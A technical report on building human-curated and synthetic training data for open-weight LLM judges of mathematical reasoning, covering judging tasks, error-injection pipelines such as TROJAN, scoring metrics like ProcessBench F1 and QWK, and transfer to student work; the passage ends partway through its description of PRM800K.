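# Human-curated and synthetic data for training open models to judge reasoning

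## What a judging example contains and how a trained judge is measured

In this report, a judge is a large language model that evaluates the reasoning in an answer. Research papers also call such models evaluators, verifiers, critics or generative reward models. Given a mathematics problem and a worked solution, a judge returns a verdict, such as "incorrect" or "the first error is in step 2". It often also writes a critique, the reasoning that leads to the verdict. Developers use judges to score benchmarks, pick the best of several sampled answers, and supply the reward when training other models.

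Any capable model can judge from a prompt, but many developers fine-tune an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and modify, by training it further on examples of judging. Some of the reasons are practical. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) points out that the cost of a commercial judge grows with every solution and token, that the material leaves the local network, that the provider can change the model without notice, and that remote calls are slow. Fine-tuning can also make a model a better judge. In the essay-scoring study *When Rubrics Change* (2026), it raised the F1 score of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.222 to 0.353, and the best fine-tuned version did about as well as a prompted GPT-5-mini. In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues, 2026), a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model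 scored 90.4, compared with 78.6 for the best prompted frontier model. However, the six criteria in that study were narrow yes-or-no questions, and none involved marking a mathematical argument.

For reasoning, the results are more mixed. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuned open judges, called FARE, with a prompted GPT-5. The larger FARE judge matched GPT-5 at locating errors in solutions but scored only 64% at choosing between two difficult answers, against GPT-5's 85%. Sometimes an open model needs no tuning. When Laddha and colleagues gave the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 a reference answer or solution to compare against, its verdicts were right 89.55% of the time. Fine-tuning probably adds least when the judge has such a reference, so claims about judging are hard to interpret without knowing the task.

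### One solution, five tasks

Take the equation 3(x − 2) = x + 8, whose answer is x = 7, and suppose that a model solves it like this:

- Step 0: Expand the bracket: 3x − 6 = x + 8.
- Step 1: Subtract x from both sides: 2x − 6 = 8.
- Step 2: Move the 6 to the right-hand side: 2x = 2.
- Step 3: Divide by 2: x = 1.

Step numbering starts at 0, as in much of the data for this task, so the faulty third step is step 2. It subtracts 6 from the right-hand side instead of adding it. The correct line is 2x = 14.

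Xu and colleagues describe a judge as a function that maps an input (p, q, R) to an output (c, j). The protocol p contains the instructions that name the task and the criteria, q is the problem, and R is the set of responses to evaluate. The output is a critique c and a verdict j. The same flawed solution yields five judging examples with different choices of p and R.

| Task | What the judge receives besides the problem | Label |
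|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | The flawed solution as A, a correct solution ending in x = 7 as B | B |
| First-error location | The flawed solution with its steps numbered 0 to 3 | 2 (−1 would mean "no error") |
| Checking with a reference | The flawed solution and the reference answer x = 7 | Incorrect |
| Checking without a reference | The flawed solution alone | Incorrect |
| Grading | The flawed solution and a marking scheme: one mark per correct line | 2 out of 4 |

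The label is the verdict used as the correct answer in training. The same critique would fit most of the rows: "Steps 0 and 1 are right. Step 2 should add 6 to both sides, which gives 2x = 14 and x = 7." A developer can also omit the critique and train the model to give the verdict straight away, which is called direct judgement.

The five examples share a solution but differ in difficulty. With a reference answer, the judge only has to notice that 1 is not 7, and for this task Xu and colleagues instruct the judge to ignore any errors in the reasoning. Without the reference, the judge has to redo the algebra or substitute x = 1 into the equation. Substitution would also be enough for the pairwise comparison, but locating the error requires reading the steps.

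*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test of error location, asks only for the earliest error because the correctness of later steps is debatable. Once a solution contains a wrong value, later steps can follow valid rules and still be useless, as Step 3 above does. An examiner who gives credit for carrying an earlier mistake through correctly would award 3 marks instead of 2, so a grade is an incomplete label without its marking scheme.

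### Where the four parts come from

A judging example has four parts (problem, solution, label and critique), and each has its own source. The equation above might come from a textbook and the four steps from a small open model. The label "incorrect" could come from a teacher who read the solution, a program that compared x = 1 with the answer key, or a second model that assessed the solution. Or somebody could have changed the 14 to a 2 in a correct solution, in which case the label existed before the flawed solution did. The critique might come from another source, or the example might not have one.

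This makes "human data" and "synthetic data" awkward categories. If a program produces the label by consulting an answer key that a person wrote, either term could apply. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of language models as judges, sorts training data into manually labelled and synthetic, but its manually labelled group includes a project in which GPT-4 drafted the judgements and people checked and revised them. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adds a semi-automated category for such mixtures. A workable convention is to call data human-curated when people wrote or checked the labels or critiques, and synthetic when a model or program supplied them. It is still necessary to specify which part of the example the term describes, because models usually write the solutions in both cases.

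Existing datasets show how the sources combine. PRM800K is a training set in which people marked the individual steps of model solutions. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) is a test made up of answer pairs. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents two sets of deliberately damaged proofs: Trojan-Bench(H), made by hand, and Trojan-Bench(S), made with a model.

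| Dataset | Problems | Solutions | Labels | Critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | MATH, a collection of competition problems | One model | People, step by step | None |
| JudgeBench | Existing hard question sets | GPT-4o | Programs that check against known answers | None |
| Trojan-Bench(H) | The 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad | Reference proofs into which people put errors | Grades from people | People |
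| Trojan-Bench(S) | Four competitions from 2025 and 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, putting errors into reference proofs | Target grades set in advance, which the same model checks | The same model |

Even the last row is not purely synthetic, because the model works from a reference proof and a marking scheme, and its prompt includes one example of an error that a person injected. In JudgeBench, programs produce the labels, but a model helps filter them. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini check each response separately and dropped those on which it disagreed with the program. Inspection showed that the disagreements were about formatting.

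The judging task limits which sources of labels can be used. An answer key is enough to label the equation's solution "incorrect" or to prefer B to A, but not to identify step 2 as the error or to grade the solution 2 out of 4. For those labels, a person or a model has to read the steps, or someone has to plant the error at a known place. Step labels can also come from roll-out labelling, in which a model finishes the solution several times from each step and a program counts how often it reaches the right answer.

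### What each training method needs

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce a target text, token by token. Each example must therefore contain a complete output in the form the judge should later give. For the first-error task, that means a critique of step 2 followed by the verdict "2". Labels do not include critiques, and Xu and colleagues observe that data for training judges seldom comes with correct ones. Developers can pay people to write critiques, copy them from a stronger model, or use rejection sampling, which means sampling several critiques from a model and keeping those whose verdict matches the label. Zangooei and colleagues combined the last two methods, using critiques from the model in training wherever it reached the right verdict and from a stronger model only where it did not. For direct judgement, SFT needs only the label.

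Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses items that each contain one input and two outputs, one preferred and one rejected. Training raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one. For the flawed solution above, the preferred output might be the critique that ends in "2", and the rejected one a critique that places the error in step 3. A DPO item compares two judgements of the same input, unlike a pairwise judging example, which compares two solutions. Rejected judgements are easy to obtain because the model's own failures can be used. But a developer who relies on those failures needs inputs that the model judges correctly only some of the time, because an input that it always judges correctly yields no rejected judgement. Li and colleagues describe other ways to get the pairs, including one in which the model rates the quality of its own judgements.

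Reinforcement learning on verdicts requires the least written material. The developer supplies inputs and labels, the model generates its own critiques and verdicts, and an attempt earns a reward when its verdict matches the label. Nobody has to write or check a critique. Because the reward depends only on the verdict, a sound critique earns no more than a lucky guess. Lucky guesses are common when there are few possible verdicts. A blind guess is right half the time on a pair, but only one time in five on a four-step solution, where the verdict can be −1, 0, 1, 2 or 3. Xu and colleagues call the method computationally demanding and its training pipelines relatively brittle, and say this is why judges trained this way have typically seen small amounts of data for a single task. They prefer repeated rounds of rejection sampling followed by SFT, which also requires only inputs and labels.

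### How researchers score a judge

For checking a solution as correct or incorrect, plain accuracy is a natural measure. The other tasks need more care.

*ProcessBench F1* is the usual score for locating errors. The test contains 3,400 model solutions, mostly to competition-level problems, in which human experts marked the first wrong step. Let a be the share of flawed solutions for which the judge names exactly that step, and b the share of sound solutions for which it reports no error. The score is the harmonic mean of the two:

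F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A judge that gets 50% on flawed solutions and 90% on sound ones has an F1 of 2 × 50 × 90 / 140 = 64.3, below the ordinary average of 70. The formula lowers the score of a judge that does much better on one kind of solution than the other. A judge that approved every solution would get 0% on flawed solutions and 100% on sound ones, so its F1 would be 0. Its plain accuracy would be 48% on the test's grade-school problems, where 193 of 400 solutions are sound, and 24% on the hardest portion, where 241 of 1,000 are. This F1 differs from the standard F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

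*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still uses this measure, applying it to a process reward model, which scores each step instead of the whole solution. Such a model outputs only scores, so the researchers treat the first step that scores below 0.5 as its answer.

*Consistent accuracy* accounts for a known weakness in pairwise judging, the tendency to favour an answer because of its position. Researchers show the judge each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) counts a pair as correct only if the judge picks the better answer both times. Random guessing then scores 25%, and a judge that always picks the first answer scores 0, although its ordinary accuracy would be near 50%. For judges that may declare a tie, Tan and colleagues also accept one tie plus one correct verdict.

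Consistent accuracy scores are lower than most readers would expect. If a judge reliably recognises the better answer in some pairs and guesses at random in the rest, a consistent accuracy of 60% corresponds to an ordinary accuracy of about 73%. Some benchmarks show each pair of answers in only one order, so their scores are not comparable with those from benchmarks that use both orders.

*Quadratic weighted kappa* (QWK) measures agreement between two sets of grades. Suppose there are K possible grades. Let Oᵢⱼ be the number of solutions to which one grader gives grade i and the other gives grade j, and let Eᵢⱼ be the number one would expect if each grader kept the same overall spread of grades but the two graded independently. Then

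κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (K − 1)²

On the Olympiad scale of 0 to 7, a three-mark disagreement has nine times the weight of a one-mark disagreement (9/49 compared with 1/49). Identical grades give a QWK of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (2026) cites the conventional reading, in which values from 0.61 to 0.80 indicate substantial agreement and higher values indicate almost perfect agreement.

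The two human annotators of Trojan-Bench(H) had a QWK of 0.76 with each other and gave exactly the same grade to only 58% of the proofs, so a QWK near 0.76 is a more sensible expectation for a judge than 1. The prompted models that Ospanov and colleagues tested on the same proofs stayed below 0.70 with a reference solution and marking scheme, and reached at most 0.53 without them.

Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) warn in *RefGrader* that QWK can be low even when raw agreement is high. This can happen on hard problems, where most solutions earn the same low grade, because the agreement expected by chance is also high. In their sample of Olympiad proofs, a grader that always gave the most common grade would be within one mark of the human grade 56% of the time, even after they had discarded most of the zeros, but its QWK would be exactly 0. Whether QWK or raw agreement is more informative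 depends on the use, and Mahdavi and colleagues report several measures.

*Best-of-N* measures how useful a judge is for choosing among solutions. A model samples N solutions to each problem, the judge chooses one, and the score is the share of problems for which the chosen solution is right. The score has a ceiling because the judge cannot choose a right answer that is not among the N. In one setting used by Xu and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B solved 24.7% of a set of competition problems with a single answer, while perfect choice among ten answers would have solved 53.5%. A best-of-10 score is hard to interpret without both figures. Zheng and colleagues, who designed ProcessBench, object that the measure depends heavily on the model that generates the solutions and does not show in detail how well a judge assesses individual steps. In the equation example, a judge could choose the solution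 ending in x = 7 without knowing where the other one went wrong.

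## Choosing the solutions the judge learns from

Sound solutions are easy to get from textbooks, competition archives and strong models. Choosing flawed ones takes more thought, because a judge learns to recognise the kinds of error in its training data, which may differ from the errors it has to judge later. Developers can sample solutions from a model and keep whatever mistakes it makes, damage correct solutions on purpose, or collect solutions that people wrote. Some combine these methods, as in the training mixture for the FARE judges, which contains both sampled and deliberately damaged solutions.

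### Sampling solutions and grading them

Generate-then-grade starts from problems with known final answers. A model attempts each problem many times, and a program labels each solution by comparing its final answer with the answer key. The flawed solutions contain errors the model actually made, and the labels cost almost nothing.

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* builds its training pairs from two question sets with checkable answers: DeepScaleR, which contains 40,000 Olympiad-style mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, which contains multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects. It samples several answers to each question from each of nine models, marks them against the key, and pairs each correct answer with an incorrect one from the same model. If a pair could combine a strong model's correct answer with a weak model's wrong one, a judge could score well by recognising the stronger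 model's style, without checking the answers.

Not every question yields a pair. If a model solves a question with probability p, the chance that n samples include at least one right and one wrong answer is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 20 samples, a question that the model solves half the time almost certainly yields a pair of one right and one wrong answer. The chance falls to 64% at a success rate of 5% and to 18% at a success rate of 1%, so the hardest questions tend to drop out, as do the easiest. Among the remaining questions, one with ten right and ten wrong answers gives 100 possible pairs, while one with one right and nineteen wrong answers gives only 19. A developer who keeps every pair therefore trains mostly on questions of middling difficulty, which a limit on the number of pairs per question prevents.

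The main weakness of the method is that a right answer does not guarantee right reasoning. In *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a commercial model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to check whether responses to questions about tables misquoted a value or left out a row. The open model Qwen3-8B made such errors in 34% of its responses on FinQA, a set of questions about financial data, and 57% of the responses with an error still reached the right answer. About 30% of its right answers therefore came with a misread table. On WTQ, a more general set of table questions, the same calculation gives 9%.

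These figures are rough, because three annotators who checked a sample of Sonnet's judgements found about 93% of them correct. But generate-then-grade would label all of those responses correct, and a judge trained on them would learn to approve the errors. This matters less if the judge only has to predict whether the final answer is right. The method does not work for proofs, which often have no final answer to compare.

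### Putting errors into correct solutions

Error injection reverses the order of work. A developer starts from a correct solution, decides what should be wrong with it, makes the change, and records the position or cost of the error as the label. The 14 changed to a 2 in the equation example is an error of this kind. (Meta's Self-Taught Evaluator gets its worse answers differently, by having a model answer a slightly altered question.)

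The version that takes the least work follows fixed rules. To make flawed examples for a table-reading judge, Yang and colleagues started from model responses with correct final answers. Two of their rules swapped a value the response had used with another value from the same column or the same row. A third deleted the table row that contained the value, and the last deleted an item from a list in the response. When a rule edits the table, the response stays the same and becomes wrong only because it no longer matches the table. The researchers then ran Qwen3-8B three more times and kept only the cases in which the final answer changed, which suggested that the edit had created a real mismatch.

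People can also inject errors by hand, as Ospanov and colleagues did to make Trojan-Bench(H) from the six proof problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). For each flawed proof, they drew a target grade at random, matched the parts of the reference proof to the lines of the marking scheme, and introduced errors that should bring the grade down to the target. A proof with an error in a fundamental step also lost marks on later lines of the scheme. Two experts then graded all 48 proofs independently, discussed their disagreements and agreed on one grade for each. Logical gaps make up 27 of the 71 injected errors, partly because they are easy to control and to spot, so even a hand-made set does not have the mix of errors that solvers would produce.

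### The TROJAN pipeline

To produce more damaged proofs than people could make by hand, the same team built TROJAN, a pipeline that uses Claude Opus 4.6 to do the damage. The model receives a problem, a reference proof, a marking scheme and a score profile, which states how many marks the finished proof should earn on each line of the scheme. It then works in a loop.

1. The model writes a proof to fit the profile. Where the profile gives full marks, it may paraphrase the reference. Where marks are missing, it introduces a believable error of matching size: an unchecked edge case for one mark out of three, say, or a missing argument for all three. It also writes notes that name each error and explain the deduction, and these serve as the critique.
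2. With a separate prompt, the same model grades the proof line by line and compares the result with the profile. If an error is too mild or too severe, it suggests a revision.
3. The model revises the proof with the smallest edits that would fix the mismatch.
4. The loop ends when the check has accepted the proof in two consecutive rounds, or after five rounds at most.

An injected error can be very small, as in the worked example that the model receives with its instructions. The problem is to prove that, for every large enough odd n, all the digits of nᵏ in base 2n exceed a given number d. The reference proof includes an early remark that nᵏ has at most k digits, because nᵏ < (2n)ᵏ. The damaged version is almost identical but omits this remark. It loses one mark out of seven because it doesn't justify looking at only k digits.

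The check in step 2 is weaker than a blind regrade because its prompt includes the target marks. Ospanov and colleagues therefore had experts grade some of the output. To choose the loop's settings, they first compared 13 combinations, using ten proofs for each. The chosen combination reached a QWK of 0.88 between target and expert grades, while longer loops, with a limit of nine rounds, reached between 0.57 and 0.74. The 0.88 is probably too high, because it is the best result from 13 small samples.

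In a later, more informative audit, two experts graded 50 of the synthetic proofs. Their grades agreed with the targets as closely as with each other, with a QWK of 0.78 in both cases, but the size of the errors suggests that the synthetic labels are less reliable than an expert's. The two experts never differed by more than one mark, while 17% of the targets differed from the experts' grade by more than one mark and 10% by more than two. If the sample is representative, about 34 of the 200 proofs in the finished set, Trojan-Bench(S), have a label that is off by at least two marks.

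### Collecting work by people

Student work already contains human errors, but it needs a lot of preparation. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) started with handwritten answers to three high-school assessments from autumn 2025, on topics such as trigonometric functions, sequences and conic sections. Software turned the scans into text. People screened out sheets too messy to transcribe, and a model that can read images corrected the transcriptions against the scans while preserving what the student had written, including the mistakes. A second pass removed answers whose transcription errors might still affect the grade. The researchers also removed personal information and matched each answer to its score.

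This left 359 usable answers, from which they chose 16 for each of 14 problems, 224 in all. Experts gave each answer a total score and marks for individual steps. To check how much later disagreement might come from the marking itself, a second evaluator regraded 50 answers without seeing the first grades. The two graders gave the same score 82% of the time and never differed by two marks or more. They agreed much more closely than graders did on the Olympiad proofs, probably because the school problems have more detailed step-by-step marking schemes, which leave less to interpretation.

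### Balancing verdicts, lengths and generators

If the sound and flawed solutions differ systematically in anything besides the errors, the judge can use that difference as a shortcut instead of relying on the errors. When the judge trains on pairs of one better and one worse solution, the better one should come first in half of the pairs, or the judge may learn to prefer a position.

Single solutions need more deliberate balancing because models differ so much in how often they err. On WTQ, Yang and colleagues found table-reading errors in 6% of the responses from gpt-oss-20b and 46% of those from Llama 4 Scout. A judge trained on gpt-oss-20b's raw output could be right 94% of the time by approving everything. For the first stage of training, Yang and colleagues used a balanced set of 2,000 flawed and sound items. The spread of grades also matters for graded solutions. Trojan-Bench(H) uses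 random target grades to provide that spread, and Mao and colleagues chose 59 weak, 97 middling and 68 strong student answers.

Length is another possible shortcut, and judges already tend to favour longer answers. In sampled data, wrong solutions may be longer or shorter than right ones, depending on the model. A developer can match each right solution with the wrong one closest to it in length, then test how well length alone predicts the label in the finished set. Injected errors usually change the length very little, although an omission shortens the proof, as the missing remark about digits does. But when a damaged proof is paired with its own original, the judge can look for the one passage that differs and ignore everything else.

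The sound and flawed solutions should also come from the same writers. If the sound examples were human reference proofs and the flawed ones were Claude's versions of them, a judge could learn to tell the two writers apart. TROJAN reduces this risk because Claude also writes the full-mark passages. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* uses several generators for each dataset but only one within each pair, which adds variety without letting the judge rely on who wrote each solution.

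### Whether injected errors prepare a judge for real ones

Injected errors are useful only if a judge that learns from them can also find errors that nobody planted. A first step is to check whether model-made errors are as hard to grade as human-made ones. Ospanov and colleagues tested prompted models on 48 proofs of each kind, all for USAMO 2025 problems. The models graded the human-made set less accurately on average, with QWK 0.07 lower and root-mean-square error 0.12 marks higher.

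The human-made errors seem to be harder, but the labels differ too. The human-made proofs have a grade that two experts agreed on, while the synthetic ones have the grade Claude was aiming for. Models may agree better with a grade simply because it came from a model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was an exception, agreeing more closely with the labels on the human-made set.

The team then fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, on the synthetic proofs. They updated all the weights of the 9B model. For the 27B model they used LoRA, which takes less compute and trains a small number of added weights. These are the results when the judge had a reference solution and a marking scheme. The last column gives the average difference, in marks, between the judge's grade and the experts' grade.

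| Model | Test | Test problems also in training? | QWK before and after | Average over-grading before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B | USAMO 2025 | Yes | 0.02 → 0.35 | 3.23 → 0.27 |
| 9B | USAMO 2025 | No | 0.02 → 0.23 | 3.23 → 0.17 |
| 27B | USAMO 2025 | Yes | 0.36 → 0.47 | 1.54 → 0.77 |
| 9B | ProofBench | No | 0.70 → 0.79 | 1.11 → 0.15 |
| 27B | ProofBench | No | 0.80 → 0.81 | 0.41 → −0.12 |

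The main test set was most probably the 48 human-graded proofs of Trojan-Bench(H). The caption over the main results describes models "on TROJAN synthetic samples", which could mean that the test proofs were synthetic, but the text refers to agreement with human grading. The appendix makes human-graded proofs much more likely. It reports another experiment, tested only on USAMO 2025, in which the untrained 9B model has exactly the same scores, so the two tests almost certainly used the same proofs. The caption's wording also reappears over the results on ProofBench, a separate collection of model-written proofs with expert grades, where it can only refer to the training data.

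That answer creates a problem because the training data included synthetic proofs for the same six problems, so the fine-tuned models had already been trained on the reference solutions and marking schemes. When the team left those problems out of training, the 9B model reached 0.23 instead of 0.35, keeping roughly two-thirds of the gain. Some of the drop may come from having less training data, since the excluded proofs were about a quarter of the set. There is no such control for the 27B model on USAMO 2025.

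Before training, the 9B model gave proofs over three marks too many on average, and training mainly removed that leniency. Both the trained and untrained versions graded without reasoning at length first. In the study's main tests, where models reasoned before grading by default, the untrained 9B model scored about 0.31 on the human-made proofs, higher than the 0.23 it reached after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on synthetic proofs may therefore have helped this model little more than letting it reason first would have. Reasoning did not help the 27B model in the same way; it scored about 0.29 in the main tests. Without a reference solution and marking scheme, neither model learned to grade these proofs, and both ended with a QWK of 0.06 or 0.07.

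ProofBench provides the better evidence of transfer. Its proofs contain errors that models made on their own, different experts graded them, and the team excluded any overlap with the training problems. The 9B model improved from 0.70 to 0.79, so training on errors that Claude planted helped it grade unplanted errors. The 27B model already scored 0.80 before training and barely changed, although its root-mean-square error fell from 1.81 to 1.44 marks.

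The much lower scores on the USAMO proofs may be due to how the team made the proofs. A proof altered from a correct one keeps the right outline and names the right theorems, even when a central definition is wrong. When given the marking scheme, some models award marks for those surface features. With the scheme, Kimi-K2.5 gave full marks in all 16 attempts to a proof that the experts had graded 0. Without it, the model's average grade was 0.69.

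These results don't show that synthetic proofs are as good as human-made ones for training, because the team reserved Trojan-Bench(H) for testing and did not train a judge on it. The results also don't show which model should do the injecting. The team also tried DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a weaker generator, and the 9B judge again improved, to 0.23. But the Claude figures in that comparison match the run that included the USAMO 2025 problems, so the comparison doesn't establish which generator is better.

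Yang and colleagues compared real and injected errors as training data, though both sets came from models or programs. They trained two versions of a 4-billion-parameter judge from Qwen3-4B-Instruct to detect whether part of a response misquoted or omitted table data. The first version was trained on Qwen3-8B's responses to the WTQ training questions, which contained real errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled these responses, giving 2,000 items for supervised fine-tuning and 5,712 for reinforcement learning. For the second version, the flawed items were made with the swapping and deleting rules, so the edits determined the labels.

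The test contained 3,600 response segments, half of them flawed, from three models and three question sets. The judge trained on real errors reached a standard F1 score of 78.2, compared with 69.5 for the untrained model. Flagging every segment would score 66.7, so the untrained model was only slightly better than that. The trained judge also improved on models and question sets it hadn't seen, even though its training examples all came from one model answering one set of questions.

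The judge trained on injected errors improved when either the solver or the question set was familiar. Its performance fell when both were unfamiliar, on Llama 4 Scout's responses to FinQA, which uses financial tables. Yang and colleagues suggest that the judge learned peculiarities of the injected errors instead of how to read tables carefully. Their filter may have contributed, because it kept only errors that changed the final answer. Among the WTQ responses in which Qwen3-8B made a real table-reading error, 47% still reached the correct answer. The injected set therefore had few or no examples of such harmless errors.

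The comparison somewhat favours the judge trained on real errors, because Sonnet labelled both that judge's training set and the test set, although for the test it also had the right answer to each question. That judge could gain by learning Sonnet's labelling habits, while the judge trained on injected errors had less opportunity to do so. Still, this advantage would not easily explain why the judge trained on injected errors improved on familiar material and got worse elsewhere.

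Taken with the ProofBench result, this suggests that the quality of the injected errors matters. Claude's errors, which had to be believable and fit into the argument, transferred to real mistakes, while mechanical swaps did not transfer well. The two studies differ in task, model size and test, so this is only a reasonable guess.

### Answers from newer models and questions the judge has not seen

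Real errors can also go out of date, because a judge trained on today's models will soon have to evaluate answers from better ones, whose mistakes may be different. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* tested this by dividing the nine generators into two groups. The weaker group, which included Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, solved 17% to 26% of the DeepScaleR problems in a single attempt. The stronger group, which included Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B, solved 42% to 50%. The paper calls the groups older and newer, which is mostly accurate, although Ministral-8B, in the weaker group, came out a month after two of the stronger models.

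They trained three models as judges on pairs from each group, with SFT, DPO or both. They then measured consistent accuracy on questions that were not in the training data. Write A(t, e) for the consistent accuracy of a judge trained on answers from group t and tested on answers from group e. The table gives three differences in percentage points:

- Ageing is A(old, new) − A(old, old), the change when a judge trained on older answers moves to newer ones.
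- Refresh is A(new, new) − A(old, new), the gain on newer answers from training on newer answers.
- Backward is A(new, old) − A(old, old), the effect of the same replacement on older answers.

| Judge | Training | Ageing | Refresh | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | −4.1 | +0.3 | −1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | −5.5 | +7.0 | +0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT and DPO | −3.2 | +4.0 | −0.9 |
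| Ministral-8B | SFT | −4.0 | +2.0 | −3.3 |
| Ministral-8B | DPO | −1.6 | +4.3 | +0.7 |
| Ministral-8B | SFT and DPO | −3.5 | +7.6 | +2.1 |
| Mistral-24B | SFT | −0.9 | +1.1 | −1.6 |
| Mistral-24B | DPO | −3.2 | +4.4 | −2.3 |
| Mistral-24B | SFT and DPO | −6.2 | +5.9 | −2.9 |

Every judge trained on older answers did worse on newer ones. The difficulty of the newer answers cannot fully explain this, because in eight of the nine cases, judges trained on newer answers did better on newer answers than on older ones. The refresh column controls for difficulty by comparing both judges on the same test. Training on newer answers improved performance on newer answers in all nine cases, by 4.1 points on average, and reduced performance on older answers by only 1.1 points on average. If a developer can sample from only one group, the stronger group is the better choice.

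Fresh answers added at most 2.0 points with SFT alone, but between 4.0 and 7.6 points when training included DPO. New data may therefore help little when a model is trained only to imitate correct critiques.

An existing judge does not always need to be retrained from scratch. The researchers also took judges trained with DPO on older answers and trained them further on newer ones. On newer answers, these judges came within 0.7 points of a judge trained only on newer answers for the two Mistral AI models, and within 3.3 points for Llama. On older answers, they did slightly better than a judge trained only on newer answers in two cases and slightly worse in the third.

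New questions caused a larger loss than new solvers did. The researchers sampled fresh answers to training questions and compared the judges' accuracy on these with their accuracy on unseen questions, keeping the generators the same. Accuracy was lower on the unseen questions in 17 of 18 combinations, by about 5 points on average and by 10.2 points in the worst case. The largest judge, Mistral-24B, lost the most. The judges may have partly memorised the answers to the training questions, which would help them judge any new solution to those questions.

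Whatever the cause, a developer should split training and test data by problem, not by solution. Splitting sampled solutions at random puts the same problems in both sets and makes the judge look several points better than it is. The same effect probably explains the fall from 0.35 to 0.23 in the TROJAN experiment.

### Students' own solutions

The largest change of solver is from a model to a person. Mao and colleagues compared the two by pairing each of 224 student answers with a solution from a model told to write as a student would, using both weaker and stronger models. Experts graded both sets by the same process. Four prompted models then judged the solutions, each given the reference solution and its step-by-step marks.

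| Judge | Exact grade, model-written | Exact grade, students | Off by 2 or more marks, model-written | Off by 2 or more marks, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.6% | 37.7% | 12.8% | 28.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 57.8% | 37.9% | 17.4% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.6% | 33.9% | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37.4% | 25.9% | 43.4% | 48.7% |

All four judges did worse on student work, and the two best ones lost 20 and 30 percentage points of exact agreement. Human graders almost never disagreed by two marks on these answers, so vague marking schemes don't explain the drop. A difference in the number of mistakes to find doesn't explain it either, since the experts marked more error segments in the model-written set (328) than in the student set (278).

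The models tended to repeat similar mistakes more than students did. Mao and colleagues converted each error segment into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured its distance from the nearest other errors. The average distance was 0.114 for model-written errors and 0.176 for students' errors. Students' next steps were also harder for a language model to predict. TROJAN's instructions call for errors that an imperfect student might plausibly make, but model-written errors seem to cover only some of the mistakes students make.

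Gemini 3 Pro missed the expert grade by two or more marks in 64 cases. In 26 of these, it deducted the wrong number of marks for an error, often by giving credit for working that followed from a miscalculation when the marking scheme gave none. In another 20, it was too lenient about gaps in the logic. The remaining 18 involved skipped steps or unusual presentation.

Simple remedies did not help much. Asking Gemini to verify each answer before scoring raised its rate of large errors from 28.7% to 34.8%. Gemini and Qwen still had less than 40% exact agreement when shown two graded answers to the same problem. The researchers also rewrote 72 badly graded student answers in a standard format while keeping the reasoning. The grades for 89% of them were still off by two or more marks, so untidy writing explains little of the gap.

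Mao and colleagues did not fine-tune a judge on student work, so we don't know whether such training would close the gap, and their results rest on only 14 problems. A judge that will mark students still needs real student answers, at least in its test set, because model-written imitations made all four judges look better than they were.

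## Collecting labels from people

Once a developer has chosen the solutions, each one needs a label. When an answer key isn't enough, the most direct way to get labels is to pay people who know the subject to read the solutions.

### What readers catch that an answer key misses

Annotators find errors even in solutions that end with the right answer. Among such solutions in ProcessBench, by Zheng and colleagues, annotators found a wrong step in 3.5% for grade-school problems, 18.8% for MATH problems and 51.8% for problems from Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four sources.

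The rate also depends on which model solved the problem. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had people check the reasoning behind correct answers to competition problems. Requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 8% and o3's by almost 30%, although the two models had found about the same number of correct answers.

Some of the errors are easy to miss. In one proof, DeepSeek's R1 showed that a sum is at least 3 − S/3 and that S is at least 3, then concluded that the sum is at least 2. But a larger S makes 3 − S/3 smaller, so the conclusion doesn't follow. The same graders noticed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had cited one geometry problem from 2004 in more than 15 proofs, often on unrelated topics, at points where it seemed to be stuck.

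### PRM800K

PRM800K, which OpenAI released in 2023, contains about 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes how it was made. Every solution came from one model, which the researchers had fine-tuned from the base GPT-4 model to write one step per line. Paid labellers, whom OpenAI found with help from the data company Scale, labelled the steps of each solution. They could see the correct final answer but no reference solution, because the researchers did not want to bias them towards one method.

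The instructions defined three labels:

- A *neutral* step is correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify.
- A *positive* step meets the same conditions and also makes progress towards the solution.
- A *negative* step is any other step.

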